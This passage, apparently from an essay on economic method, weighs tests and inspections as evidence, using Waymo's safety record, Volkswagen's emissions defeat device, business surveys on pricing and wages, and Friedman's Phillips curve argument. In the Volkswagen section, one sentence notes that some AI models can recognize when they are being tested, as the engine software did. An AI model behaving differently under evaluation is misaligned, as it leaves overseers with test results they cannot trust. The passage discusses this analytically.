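*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Google, which had 55 cars at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

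A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of passing the test by driving that far without a death. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock also considered more demanding questions. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same 100 cars. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate would also change in the meantime, since it had already fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

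Less serious accidents are easier to study. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet does no worse. For deaths, however, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale. They recommended adding simulations, mathematical modeling and focused tests of hardware and software, but warned that even these might not settle the question.

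Even without a death, Google's 1.3 million miles would be only weak evidence that a fleet is as safe as human drivers rather than five times as deadly. The safer fleet is only 1.06 times as likely to drive that far without a death. A pass from even a poor inspector, who passes 60 percent of safe fleets and 50 percent of deadly ones, would be stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

### The record of driverless cars in 2026

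Google's project became Waymo, which has since run a taxi service without drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its reported total three months earlier was 220.6 million. In that quarter, its cars drove more miles than Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would have in two years.

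The total is just short of 275 million miles, but the record includes deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving a Waymo and reports that the company's cars were not considered at fault. In two of them, a human driver struck an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, throwing them against a Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that this collision happened in Dallas in August 2026, so it falls outside the 271.3 million miles.

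The upper limit on Waymo's death rate depends heavily on whether we count the other two deaths. If we leave them out because a Waymo did not cause them, the 3/*n* rule gives a limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But the human rate includes every death on the road, whoever was to blame. If we count both deaths, the limit rises to 2.3, and we cannot rule out that the cars are involved in twice as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result about deaths.

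The driving record is enough to distinguish a fleet that matches the human death rate from one that is five times as deadly. Even counting both deaths, the record is about 5,500 times as probable for the first fleet as for the second. The comparison is rough because the human rate covers highways and country roads as well as city streets.

The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. These are the company's own comparisons, though it publishes the data behind them. In a separate comparison in July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles,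 according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) explains that the institute counted a broader range of crashes than Waymo did, which may be why it found a smaller reduction. An inspection could now add rather little for someone who wants to know whether a Waymo in Phoenix is likely to injure people.

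Waymo notes that the cities in its record have no appreciable snowfall, so a fault that appears only in snow would not show up in it. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) also reports experts' view that the data reflect limited operating conditions. Waymo is preparing to open in Denver, and its 271.3 million recorded miles only partly test the conditions there.

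The software also changes, so Waymo's total combines the miles of many releases, each to some extent a different car. Waymo examines each new release against a set of criteria before putting it on the road without a driver, rather than waiting for it to build up its own record. The company also keeps a safety case, a formal argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A safety case includes test results as well as an account of how the system works, so it is only partly an inspection in Hausman's sense.

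Waymo describes the crash data as a check on this process after the fact. If the releases it approves rarely crash, it gains confidence that its approvals will be right in new cities too. Our mechanic earned his 90 percent the same way, with two differences. Releases that Waymo rejects never carry passengers, so the public record cannot show how many would have been safe. Waymo also combines its releases to have enough miles for a comparison, so the data support its process as a whole but not its verdict on any one release.

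The driving record also could not have guided Waymo's original decision to carry passengers without a driver. Waymo began its fully driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, before it had driven the miles that now support its safety, so it had to rely on some other kind of evidence.

### Volkswagen's laboratory results

Waymo's record doesn't include snow because the company has not yet opened in snowy cities. Volkswagen's record was misleading because its software detected the test.

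Regulators in America and Europe measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles an hour. Everyone uses the same schedule so that the results are fair and repeatable, but this also lets a manufacturer know exactly what the test will look like.

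The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. The university's engine research center put the award for the work at about $69,387 (CAFEE, 2019). Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State.

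The researchers were mainly interested in nitrogen oxides, pollutants that diesel engines produce in large amounts. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road. When the California Air Resources Board tested the two worst cars in its laboratory, both passed easily, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer against a limit of about 0.043.

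All else being equal, the engineers would have expected lower emissions on the road than in the laboratory. The laboratory test includes a cold start, when engines pollute more, but the engineers made their road measurements with warm engines. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving. The engineers suggested that one car's emissions rose while it was burning soot out of its filter, but this added at most about 90 percent, far too little to explain a fifteenfold excess.

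Before the tests, the engineers had also used a scanning tool to check each car's engine computer for fault codes, and had found none. This was a kind of inspection, but it relied on what the computer reported about itself. The same computer controlled the emissions equipment, and it was working as designed.

Thompson and colleagues kept the cars in their report anonymous, accused no one of cheating, and warned against drawing conclusions about any other cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. California's regulators followed up on the discrepancy, and on September 18, 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of getting around the agency's tests.

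### What the engine software added

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the cars had passed. They studied the software in the Bosch engine computer, along with technical documents circulating among enthusiasts who modify their cars.

They found that the software assumed a test was in progress until it had evidence to the contrary. It worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set ranges, it switched on a variable that the documents call the "acoustic condition."
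2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. It held a set of stored profiles, several of which closely followed official test schedules. Once the car had strayed outside every profile, the software switched the variable off.
3. From 2009, some of the profiles also involved the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn on a dynamometer. The software ruled out these profiles if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from center for about a second.
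4. Other parts of the software used one group of engine settings while the variable was on and another while it was off.

With the variable off, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

A car with this software passes the laboratory test as reliably as a clean car does, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1, however often the test is repeated. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." The same problem applies to any system that can recognize when it is being tested, including some AI models.

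Road measurements exposed the discrepancy, and the later code inspection explained it. Driving a car on a highway with instruments in the trunk is still a test of its performance. A follower of Friedman can say that the regulators sampled the target phenomena badly and needed better road tests rather than a look under the hood. He would be right about how the fraud came to light.

The inspection did add to what the road tests had shown. Thompson and colleagues' results covered only three cars. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the test-recognition code, ran it on 926 versions of the software, and found a potential defeat device (the regulators' term for such a mechanism) in 406 of them. These came from more than a dozen models over eight years, and the search required no driving. A regulator could also learn from the code when a car would change its behavior, and use that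 to design a test that the software would not recognize.

The researchers had some outside evidence that they were reading code correctly. They found a different, timer-based device in the software of the Fiat 500X, and their findings agreed with road tests by the German transport authority. But that is one case, and they could not drive the cars behind all 406 of their Volkswagen results. They also wrote little about tampering with urea injection, the emissions system in one of the two Volkswagens from West Virginia.

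They also knew what to look for, because Volkswagen had already admitted using a defeat device. A regulator reading the same documents in 2013 would have had a much harder job. One diagram of the test-recognition logic is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page Bosch document, under a name that suggests engine noise. The regulator might well have missed it, and his report that he had found nothing would then have been very weak evidence that there was no defeat device.

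He would still have had good reason to distrust laboratory tests. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a more polluting fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and testers at the time always left it off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Anyone who knew how those engines worked could have told regulators to test the next suspect car on the road.

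## Asking businessmen how they set prices and wages

An economist can test the assumptions of the theory of the firm directly by asking businessmen how they make decisions. A group of economists at Oxford began doing this in 1936, and their work was among the surveys that Friedman refused to accept as tests.

In the theory under test, a firm expands its output until marginal cost equals marginal revenue. Rent does not affect this choice, because the firm owes the same rent however much it produces.

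### The Oxford interviews

The Oxford group sent businessmen a list of questions and then invited them to discuss their answers. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published the results on pricing in 1939. Their sample had 38 firms, made up of 33 manufacturers, 3 retailers and 2 builders (Kishore 2020, *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing*). The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin notes that the sample was unrepresentative (Mongin 1997, *The Marginalist Controversy*).

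A high proportion of these firms said they estimated the average cost of a unit at some "normal" level of output, including a share of fixed costs such as rent, and added a percentage for profit. Hall and Hitch called this rule of thumb "full cost" pricing. They thought it could produce the most profitable price only by accident, but that firms had little choice because they could not know how much they would sell at other prices.

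The method was new mainly to economists. Heflebower (1955) points out in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices* that business school texts had long described it, and that a businessman named Donaldson Brown had published a full account in 1924.

An invented example shows when the difference matters. A firm with its own brand of cigarettes spends $1 on materials and labor for each pack and $1 million a year on its building and salaried staff. It normally sells 1 million packs a year, so the full cost of a pack is $2. It adds 25 percent and charges $2.50.

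In Joan Robinson's theory of monopoly, the most profitable price satisfies (*P* − *MC*)/*P* = 1/*e*, where *P* is the price, *MC* is marginal cost, and *e* is the percentage of its sales that the firm loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. If *e* is about 1.67, the most profitable price is also 2.50, and the firm has found it by luck. How long that price remains the most profitable depends on what changes.

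| What changes | Most profitable price | Full-cost price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Half the customers leave, and the rest are just as sensitive to price | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| The building and salaries cost half as much again | $2.50 | $3.13 |
| Materials cost 50 cents more per pack | $3.75 | $3.13 |

This firm never equates marginal cost and marginal revenue. An economist who assumes that it does will still forecast the price correctly when customers leave, but not when costs rise. To tell whether a false assumption spoils a prediction, he needs to know both how the firm sets its price and which prediction he is making.

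Real firms also made exceptions to the rule. Heflebower quotes Hall and Hitch's finding that a few might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and that a larger number might charge less in a deep slump. If the cigarette firm kept adjusting its margin in this way until it maximized its profit, its price would match the maximizer's in every row of the table.

Hall and Hitch also offered an explanation of why many industries in the 1930s had cut their output rather than their prices. A firm with few competitors expects them to match a price cut but not an increase, so it would gain few customers by lowering its price and lose many by raising it. It therefore does best to leave its price alone. Paul Sweezy published the same idea independently in 1939. As Mongin points out, the explanation requires firms to try to maximize profit and to know something about demand for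 their products, which contradicts what Hall and Hitch had said about them.

### Lester's survey of Southern employers

Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, was puzzled by what happened to employment in the American South around 1940, when a minimum wage raised labor costs there relative to those in the North. Standard theory implies that Southern employers should have hired fewer workers than they otherwise would. But in some of the industries affected, employment grew more in the South than in the North.

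Lester surveyed Southern businessmen and published the results in 1946. Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu (2015), in *Average-cost pricing*, put the number of respondents at 58. They said that their hiring depended on present and expected sales, and did not describe changes in wages as important. Asked how they adjusted to higher relative costs, they gave these responses, with the most frequent first:

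1. They made production more efficient.
2. They installed labor-saving devices.
3. They tried harder to sell their products.
4. They changed prices or quality.
5. They reduced output and employment.

A textbook competitive firm would respond to higher wages by reducing output and employment, but that response ranked last among the businessmen's answers. Their most frequent answer, making production more efficient, was also awkward for the theory, because managers who could do this once wages rose had presumably been passing up profit before.

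Lester's employment figures, unlike his survey answers, are about the phenomena the theory is meant to predict. Friedman acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that Lester had cited evidence on minimum wages and on the Papen plan, a German employment scheme of 1932, and that only George Stigler had discussed it, in a brief comment. By Friedman's rule this was the evidence that mattered, though it was far from decisive. Southern employment could have grown for some other reason, and might have grown faster without the minimum wage.

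### Machlup's driver

Fritz Machlup replied to Lester, and to Hall and Hitch, later in 1946. He argued that questionnaires produce unrepresentative samples, that researchers can influence the answers without noticing, and that businessmen and economists use the same words differently. But his best-known argument was about a driver overtaking a truck.

To calculate whether it was safe to overtake, a driver would have to estimate the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, and allow for acceleration. A real driver "sizes up" the situation and goes ahead. He may take the speeds into account even if he cannot state any of them. In the same way, a manager may set a profitable price without being able to describe marginal revenue.

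This is a good answer to someone who thinks that managers must do calculations to maximize profits. It is a much weaker answer to Lester's ranking, because Lester asked employers what they did when their costs rose, and they could report that even if they couldn't explain how they decided.

In his 1966 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Theories of the Firm* (1967), Machlup argued that a single manager's reaction cannot refute the theory of the firm, because the theory is about the combined behavior of many firms. He compared it to the theory of driving, which lets us predict that fog will slow traffic but not that it will slow any particular driver.

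Machlup accepted a limit to this defence. If only a few cars are on the road, their drivers may all be confident and keep up their speed, and we would have to study the drivers themselves to predict what happens. The same is true of an industry with few firms. Heflebower wrote that Hall and Hitch were mainly studying such industries, and only 13 of their 38 respondents belonged to industries with large numbers of firms. Machlup's argument is therefore a reason to interview most of the businessmen who went to Oxford.

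### Friedman's objection and Hausman's reply

Friedman similarly imagined asking an expert billiard player how he decides where to hit the ball. The player says he "just figures it out", and rubs a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman thought a businessman's statement that he prices at average cost was about as helpful as the player's answer.

But Friedman's main objection would apply even if businessmen described their decisions perfectly. Under the relevance criterion, their descriptions are not evidence about the theory. At most they could suggest new hypotheses, such as Hall and Hitch's account of rigid prices.

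Hausman counted managers' answers among the theory's predictions. He is right if the theory includes the claim that managers calculate marginal cost and marginal revenue, in which case the Oxford interviews contradict it. If the theory claims only that managers act *as if* they made these calculations, it implies nothing about how they will describe their calculations.

Even the "as if" version of the theory has implications for what firms do after wages rise, and Lester asked about this. Employers who told him that they seldom cut output were reporting on output, which the theory is meant to predict. Friedman could still have argued that their reports were unreliable, but not that they were irrelevant.

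### How the dispute ended

American economists largely stopped arguing after a conference on price policy in the early 1950s, where Richard Heflebower reviewed the evidence. According to Mongin's summary, Heflebower found that full-cost pricing was well established only in industries with few firms, where firms either borrowed the leader's cost figures or agreed, openly or tacitly, on conventional ones. Profit margins varied with the business cycle, as did the gap between actual prices and the full-cost figure.

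Most of the audience concluded that profit maximization had survived. Mongin thinks they accepted too little evidence. Robinson's formula gives an exact relation between a firm's margin and its customers' sensitivity to price, and Heflebower could have tried at least a rough test of it. Instead, he showed only that demand had some influence on prices, which refutes a strict full-cost rule but does not show that firms maximize profits.

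Friedman had made a similar complaint about the other side. The economist R. A. Gordon wrote of an "irresistible tendency" to price at average total cost, but allowed that firms would go below it to meet competition and above it in a seller's market. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict this. The same question applies to Machlup's argument that economists could reconcile the survey answers with almost any profit-maximizing model except the simplest. Such a flexible theory is little help in predicting what a firm will charge.

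In 1967 Machlup called the result a draw, since textbooks still taught profit maximization while journals regularly published research on alternatives.

### What a manager can report

A manager usually knows how his firm calculates a price, but the firm may charge a different one. General Motors had an elaborate procedure for calculating a car's "standard price" from its full cost. In a description of the procedure quoted by Heflebower, Homer Vanderblue noted that the company's final quoted price was generally below the standard price and only occasionally above it. An executive could truthfully have said that General Motors calculated its prices from full cost, but an economist who used the formula to forecast car prices would usually have guessed too high.

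A manager's testimony is good evidence that his firm uses a cost formula, but poor evidence of how much profit the firm loses by using it. To judge whether his price is the most profitable one, he would need to know what would have happened at other prices, and Simon doubted that either the firm or an outside economist could find this out.

Researchers can fix some of the defects Machlup complained of. In 1983 Vijay Govindarajan and Robert Anthony surveyed 500 companies from the Fortune 1000 list. They gave managers a worked numerical example, which left less room for misunderstanding. Altomonte and colleagues report that 83 percent of the companies used some form of full-cost pricing and 17 percent priced from variable cost. Economists did not discuss the result. It makes Hall and Hitch's description of the procedure more credible, but it isn't evidence that a theory based on full cost would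 forecast prices better.

### Blinder's interviews about slow prices

The Princeton economist Alan Blinder used interviews to choose among twelve theories of why many prices respond slowly when costs or demand change. The opening chapter of *Asking About Prices* describes what theory and econometrics had contributed to the question as "meager". All twelve theories had been designed to explain slow price changes, so observing such changes did little to favor one theory over another.

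For their 1998 book, Blinder, Canetti and colleagues interviewed the people who set prices at 200 firms. They chose the firms at random, with each firm's chance of selection proportional to its value added. Interviewers described each theory in everyday language and asked how well it applied to the respondent's company. The researchers then turned the answers into numerical scores.

This design was partly an answer to Friedman's billiard-player argument. In *On Sticky Prices*, an earlier report on the project, Blinder agreed that the player cannot explain mechanics, but he believed that a businessman who heard the right explanation of his own behavior in plain English should recognize it.

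The explanation that did best was coordination failure, according to a class summary by Hu and McKenna, also titled *On Sticky Prices*. A firm in this position would change its price if its competitors did, but does not want to go first. Several other theories did badly. A table from the textbook publisher Macmillan gives the share of firms that accepted each of them:

| Explanation for slow prices | Firms accepting it |
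|---|---|
| Changing prices is itself costly | 30.0% |
| Customers become less sensitive to price when demand falls | 29.7% |
| Certain prices, such as $9.99, have a special appeal | 24.0% |
| Firms adjust their inventories instead | 20.9% |
| Marginal cost and markups are both constant | 19.7% |
| Bureaucracy delays decisions | 13.6% |
| Customers would take a price cut for a drop in quality | 10.0% |

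These differences matter for prediction. Suppose stores replace paper price labels with electronic ones, so that changing a price costs almost nothing. If the cost of changing labels was what kept prices still, they should now move more often. If each store was waiting for its competitors, the new labels should make little difference. A forecaster could not choose between these predictions using past records of slow price changes, but the interviews give him a reason to choose the second. He would still need to observe prices in those stores to find out whether it was right.

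Some of the percentages are more trustworthy than others. An executive has little reason to hide that he watches his competitors, but he may not like to admit that his company's bureaucracy is slow, so the low score for bureaucratic delay could partly reflect pride. It isn't embarrassing to say that $9.99 has no special appeal, so the low score for that theory is easier to believe.

The interviewers asked how much unit sales would rise if the firm cut its prices by, say, 10 percent, and 40 percent of executives said that sales would not rise at all. The economist David Denslow, in his review of *Asking About Prices*, wondered whether this was an attack on the law of demand, the principle that people buy more of a good when it is cheaper. But the answer makes sense if the executives expected competitors to match the cut, as Hall and Hitch had supposed. Even if the executives were wrong about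 their customers, their beliefs would matter to a forecaster, because a manager who expects no extra sales has little reason to cut his price.

Some of the answers were useful without any theory. Blinder (1991), in *Why Are Prices Sticky*, reported from the first 72 interviews that the median firm changed its price once a year, and that prices typically lagged three to four months behind a change in cost or demand. A forecaster can use that lag directly, and could check it against dated price lists to see whether the managers remembered accurately.

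### Bewley's interviews about wages

Wages are similarly puzzling because employers seldom cut their workers' pay when many people are out of work, even though they could presumably hire replacements for less. During the recession of the early 1990s, the Yale economist Truman Bewley asked employers why. For *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession* (1999), he interviewed more than 300 people in the northeastern United States, including managers, labor leaders, recruiters and advisers to the unemployed.

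Bewley found Blinder's work useful, but he let people describe their situation in their own terms instead of asking them to comment on economists' theories. This made them less likely to simply agree with an explanation he had suggested, but it made their answers harder to count and compare.

Managers told him that pay cuts would damage morale. Workers would resent the cut, put less into their jobs, and leave when business improved. Layoffs also hurt morale, but the people who suffered most from them no longer worked at the company. Managers did not describe unemployment as a useful threat for making people work harder, though some economists had proposed this as a reason firms pay more than the market requires.

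These answers are consistent with profit maximization. An employer who cares only about profit will still refuse to cut pay if he expects to lose more from reduced work than he saves in wages. The faulty assumption is that a worker's effort stays the same when his pay falls. Lester thought his survey cast doubt on profit maximization as a whole, but Bewley's interviews cast doubt only on this one assumption, which an economist could replace.

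The interviews also suggest when to expect exceptions to the rule that wages rarely fall. Managers said that workers would accept a pay cut if they could see that it was needed to save the firm and their jobs. An economist can therefore predict that pay cuts will be concentrated in firms that are visibly in trouble, and then check payroll records. He could not have made that prediction from a record showing only that wages rarely fall. But the interviews would improve his forecasts only if cuts were more common in those firms than his old theory implied.

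### A survey of 14,000 European firms

Altomonte and colleagues returned to Hall and Hitch's question with a far larger and more representative sample of 14,279 firms in seven European countries. They asked how firms mainly set prices in their home markets. About 37 percent said the market fixed their prices. Among those that priced from their own costs, 73 percent added a margin to total cost and 27 percent to variable cost.

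Altomonte and colleagues then asked what mattered most for the size of the margin. Of the firms that priced from total cost, 57 percent chose how demand responds to price changes. Defenders of profit maximization had explained full-cost pricing in roughly this way in the 1950s, and Altomonte and colleagues believe theirs was the first survey to ask firms about it. Many firms seem to start from total cost and then consider demand when they set the margin. The answers do not show whether the resulting prices are close to the most profitable ones.

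To check whether firms set prices the way managers say they do, the economists used records for 473 American manufacturing industries from 1952 to 2009. As in the cigarette example, a firm that prices from full cost should pass on less of a percentage rise in variable costs when fixed costs are a larger part of the total. The records fit this prediction. In one set of estimates, a 10 percent rise in the price of variable inputs raises the product's price by about 6.7 percent in an industry where fixed costs are 6 percent of sales, but by only 3.5 percent where they are 16 percent.

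The gap is too large for full-cost pricing to explain fully, since adding fixed costs to the formula should reduce the price rise by only about 1 percentage point between those two industries. When the researchers separated the kinds of fixed cost, the pay of non-production staff made a significant difference but spending on plant and equipment did not, although a full-cost formula would include both. They do not claim the result is conclusive, and the data come from American industries rather than the European firms that answered the survey.

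Altomonte and colleagues also asked why a firm that wants profit would price from total cost. In their model, the firm maximizes profit subject to a limit on its risk of making a loss. It prices from marginal cost unless that would exceed the limit, in which case it charges its expected average cost plus a fixed amount. The model implies that full-cost pricing should be more common where people are more afraid of business failure. The data fit this prediction. The share of full-cost firms is 84 percent in Spain and 62 percent in Britain, and across the seven countries it rises with a separate survey measure of the fear of failure. But seven countries is a small sample, and they may differ in other ways that affect pricing.

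The revised assumption changes the model's predictions about recessions. When productivity falls, firms that need to cover their average cost raise their prices further, and people buy less. In the economists' simulations, output and consumption respond 33 percent more strongly to the fall than in a version without the limit on losses. When productivity rises, the limit has no effect and the two versions make the same predictions, so testing the standard model only in good years would not reveal the problem. The survey gave these economists a reason to expect errors in bad years, but they would need data from actual recessions to show that the revised model forecasts them better.

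## The Phillips curve and what workers expect

Friedman did not accept managers' beliefs as evidence against the theory of the firm. But fifteen years after his essay on method, Friedman (1968) warned in *The Role of Monetary Policy* that a popular relation between inflation and unemployment would fail because of what workers believe about prices. The paper was his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. Picchio argues that Friedman broke his own rule in the address and that economics benefited as a result.

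### A curve with a good record

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British unemployment with the growth of money wages between 1861 and 1957, and found that wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices, based roughly on the previous 25 years. They presented it as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability, in which a government could get less unemployment by accepting more inflation. The central bank would increase the money supply, people would spend more, and firms would hire.

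In the 1950s and 1960s, an economist who knew how unemployment had changed could use the Phillips curve to predict the change in inflation, and vice versa, so Picchio credits the curve with narrow predictive success. Economists were less clear about why it worked. More spending might raise prices and lower unemployment separately, or it might lower unemployment first, which would push up wages and then prices. Friedman complained that his colleagues had adopted the curve without much theory.

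### Why workers take the jobs

Friedman thought Phillips had overlooked the difference between nominal wages, which are sums of money, and real wages, which are what the money will buy. Phillips had implicitly assumed that everyone expects stable prices and will keep expecting them whatever happens.

Suppose prices have been steady for years, and the central bank starts to increase the money supply faster. Prices go up by 5 percent and wages by 3 percent. Workers who still expect steady prices mistakenly think their pay buys more, so the unemployed accept jobs and people with jobs work longer hours. Employers know they are getting 5 percent more for their products, so labor has become cheaper for them and they hire more of it.

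The mistake does not last. Workers notice that prices have risen and demand higher wages, employers lose their reason to keep the extra staff, and unemployment goes back up. As Friedman put it, "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." The central bank can keep unemployment down only by making prices rise faster than workers now expect.

Friedman used the term "natural rate" for the level to which unemployment returns. He thought that minimum wages and strong unions raise it and that better information about job vacancies lowers it. He admitted that nobody knew how to estimate it accurately.

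A simple equation shows how the argument works. Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent and, in percentage points,

inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment).

As long as everyone expects 2 percent inflation, this is an ordinary Phillips curve, in which inflation equals 7 percent minus the unemployment rate. Suppose the government holds unemployment at 3 percent for three years, and each year people expect the previous year's inflation rate. In the fourth year, the government abandons this policy.

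| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Forecast from the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 6% | 8% | 7% | 1% |

The old curve is exactly right in the first year. By the fifth, the country has higher unemployment and far higher inflation than it started with, which is impossible on the old curve. Getting inflation back down to 2 percent would require as much extra unemployment as the government avoided in the first three years.

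People in this example learn faster than Friedman expected. He guessed that the first effects of unexpected inflation would last two to five years, and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. He called this a personal judgment.

Friedman's theory and the old Phillips curve make the same forecasts for the years when expectations were stable, so data from those years are not evidence for or against his theory. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the car with a faulty cooling system that had driven only on flat roads.

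### What happened in the 1970s

American inflation reached 12 percent in December 1974, and unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975. Inflation then eased for a while before climbing above 14 percent in March 1980. The old relation between inflation and unemployment seemed to have disappeared from the data.

Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, call Friedman's prediction one of the greatest successes of forecasting by a macroeconomist. Picchio goes further and writes that Friedman predicted that inflation and unemployment would both rise in the recession of 1973–75. The address contains no such dated forecast. Friedman said what would happen if a government tried to hold unemployment below its natural rate, but not when any government would try or when it would stop.

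The 1970s are strong evidence against a permanent tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, but weaker evidence for Friedman's explanation of why it failed. Oil prices soared in 1973 and 1974, which could have raised other prices and put people out of work regardless of what workers expected. Keynesian economists had built their forecasting models around Phillips curves. In *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) found that these economists looked for effects of changes in policy and behavior, and generally concluded that the causes lay elsewhere. Among them was Alan Blinder, who later interviewed firms about why they were slow to change prices.

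Most economists gave up the old curve because its predictions failed, as a follower of Friedman's 1953 rule can also point out. But Friedman's warning came several years before the worst failures, when governments still had to decide how much inflation to risk.

### How a defender could have answered Friedman

Picchio imagines a Keynesian of 1968 who had accepted the argument of the 1953 essay. Picchio claims only that a Keynesian could have argued this way, not that any did.

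The Keynesian could first dismiss Friedman's wish to explain the curve. Several causal explanations fit the same data, and Friedman himself had written that the choice among such hypotheses is partly arbitrary. The Keynesian could then argue that what mattered was the curve's reliability as a guide to policy.

If a critic objects that workers will come to expect inflation, a Keynesian could concede that the Phillips curve falsely assumes they won't. The Keynesian could then reply that the assumption that firms know all their costs is also false, and that Friedman had taught economists to ask only whether an assumption works for the purpose at hand. The Keynesian could also argue that the curve's target phenomena are inflation and unemployment rates, so workers' beliefs have no bearing on it under the relevance criterion.

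Friedman could have cited his own concession that assumptions can provide indirect evidence about a theory. In Picchio's account, the Keynesian replies that indirect evidence can support a theory but never count against it. This is the Keynesian's weakest answer, because evidence that can support a theory must also be able to count against it.

Under the strict rule, Friedman would have had to wait for the curve to fail, which he estimated could take two to five years from the start of an inflationary policy. Picchio doubts that Friedman would have been willing to keep quiet that long while governments followed a policy he expected to backfire.

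### The evidence from Brazil

Friedman had a better answer. Brazilians had recently expected prices to rise by more than 75 percent a year. When their government cut inflation to about 45 percent, unemployment at first rose sharply, because wages were still rising faster than prices. On a fixed Phillips curve, unemployment should be very low when inflation is 45 percent. This is evidence about inflation and unemployment, so Friedman could use it without breaking his rule, even in its strict form.

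In a footnote, Friedman added that the curve should be higher in periods or countries with higher average inflation. In the equation above, a country where everyone expects 10 percent inflation has inflation of 12 percent, rather than 4 percent, when unemployment is 3 percent. Friedman's impression was that economists who had estimated such curves had found roughly this pattern. The pattern is better evidence for his explanation than the events of the 1970s are, because an oil shock would not produce it.

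Friedman's case rested partly on a track record from Brazil. The Keynesian could object that Brazil was too different from the United States to be a guide. To answer that objection, Friedman needed his account of how workers form expectations, which implies that an American government could create the same conditions by letting inflation rise.

### Whether Friedman found anything new

The historian of economics James Forder has challenged the usual story of the Phillips curve, in which Friedman overturned a consensus. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* argues that in 1967 Friedman wanted to argue for policy rules over discretion and was not thinking of criticizing policy based on the curve.

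The address gives this reading some support. Friedman ended by recommending that the central bank announce a steady rate of growth for the money supply, about 3 to 5 percent a year. But he also spent several paragraphs on what he called a "basic defect" in Phillips's analysis, so the address does contain the argument about expectations, whatever larger purpose he had for it.

Picchio says his point doesn't depend on whether the history is accurate, because economists today still treat the address as a model of good work. But his claim that Friedman's contemporaries had not considered unanticipated inflation does matter to his argument. According to Mankiw and Reis, Samuelson and Solow had already suggested in 1960 that a long period of weak demand might lower people's expectations about wages and so shift the curve. They treated this as a qualification, and most readers remembered only the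 menu of choices between inflation and unemployment. Edmund Phelps also developed an argument like Friedman's at about the same time.

Economists already knew that expectations might shift the curve. Friedman added a judgment about how much, arguing that they would shift it enough to defeat any attempt to use it. Hausman asked for the same kind of judgment from his sensible mechanic.

But Friedman had not measured what workers expected. He relied on common sense about how people react when their wages buy less than they had thought, which is enough to suggest that they will catch on eventually, but not how soon. If they took twenty years, a government might still accept higher inflation in exchange for lower unemployment, but if they caught on at once, it could not lower unemployment this way even for a year.

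### Relations that change with the policy

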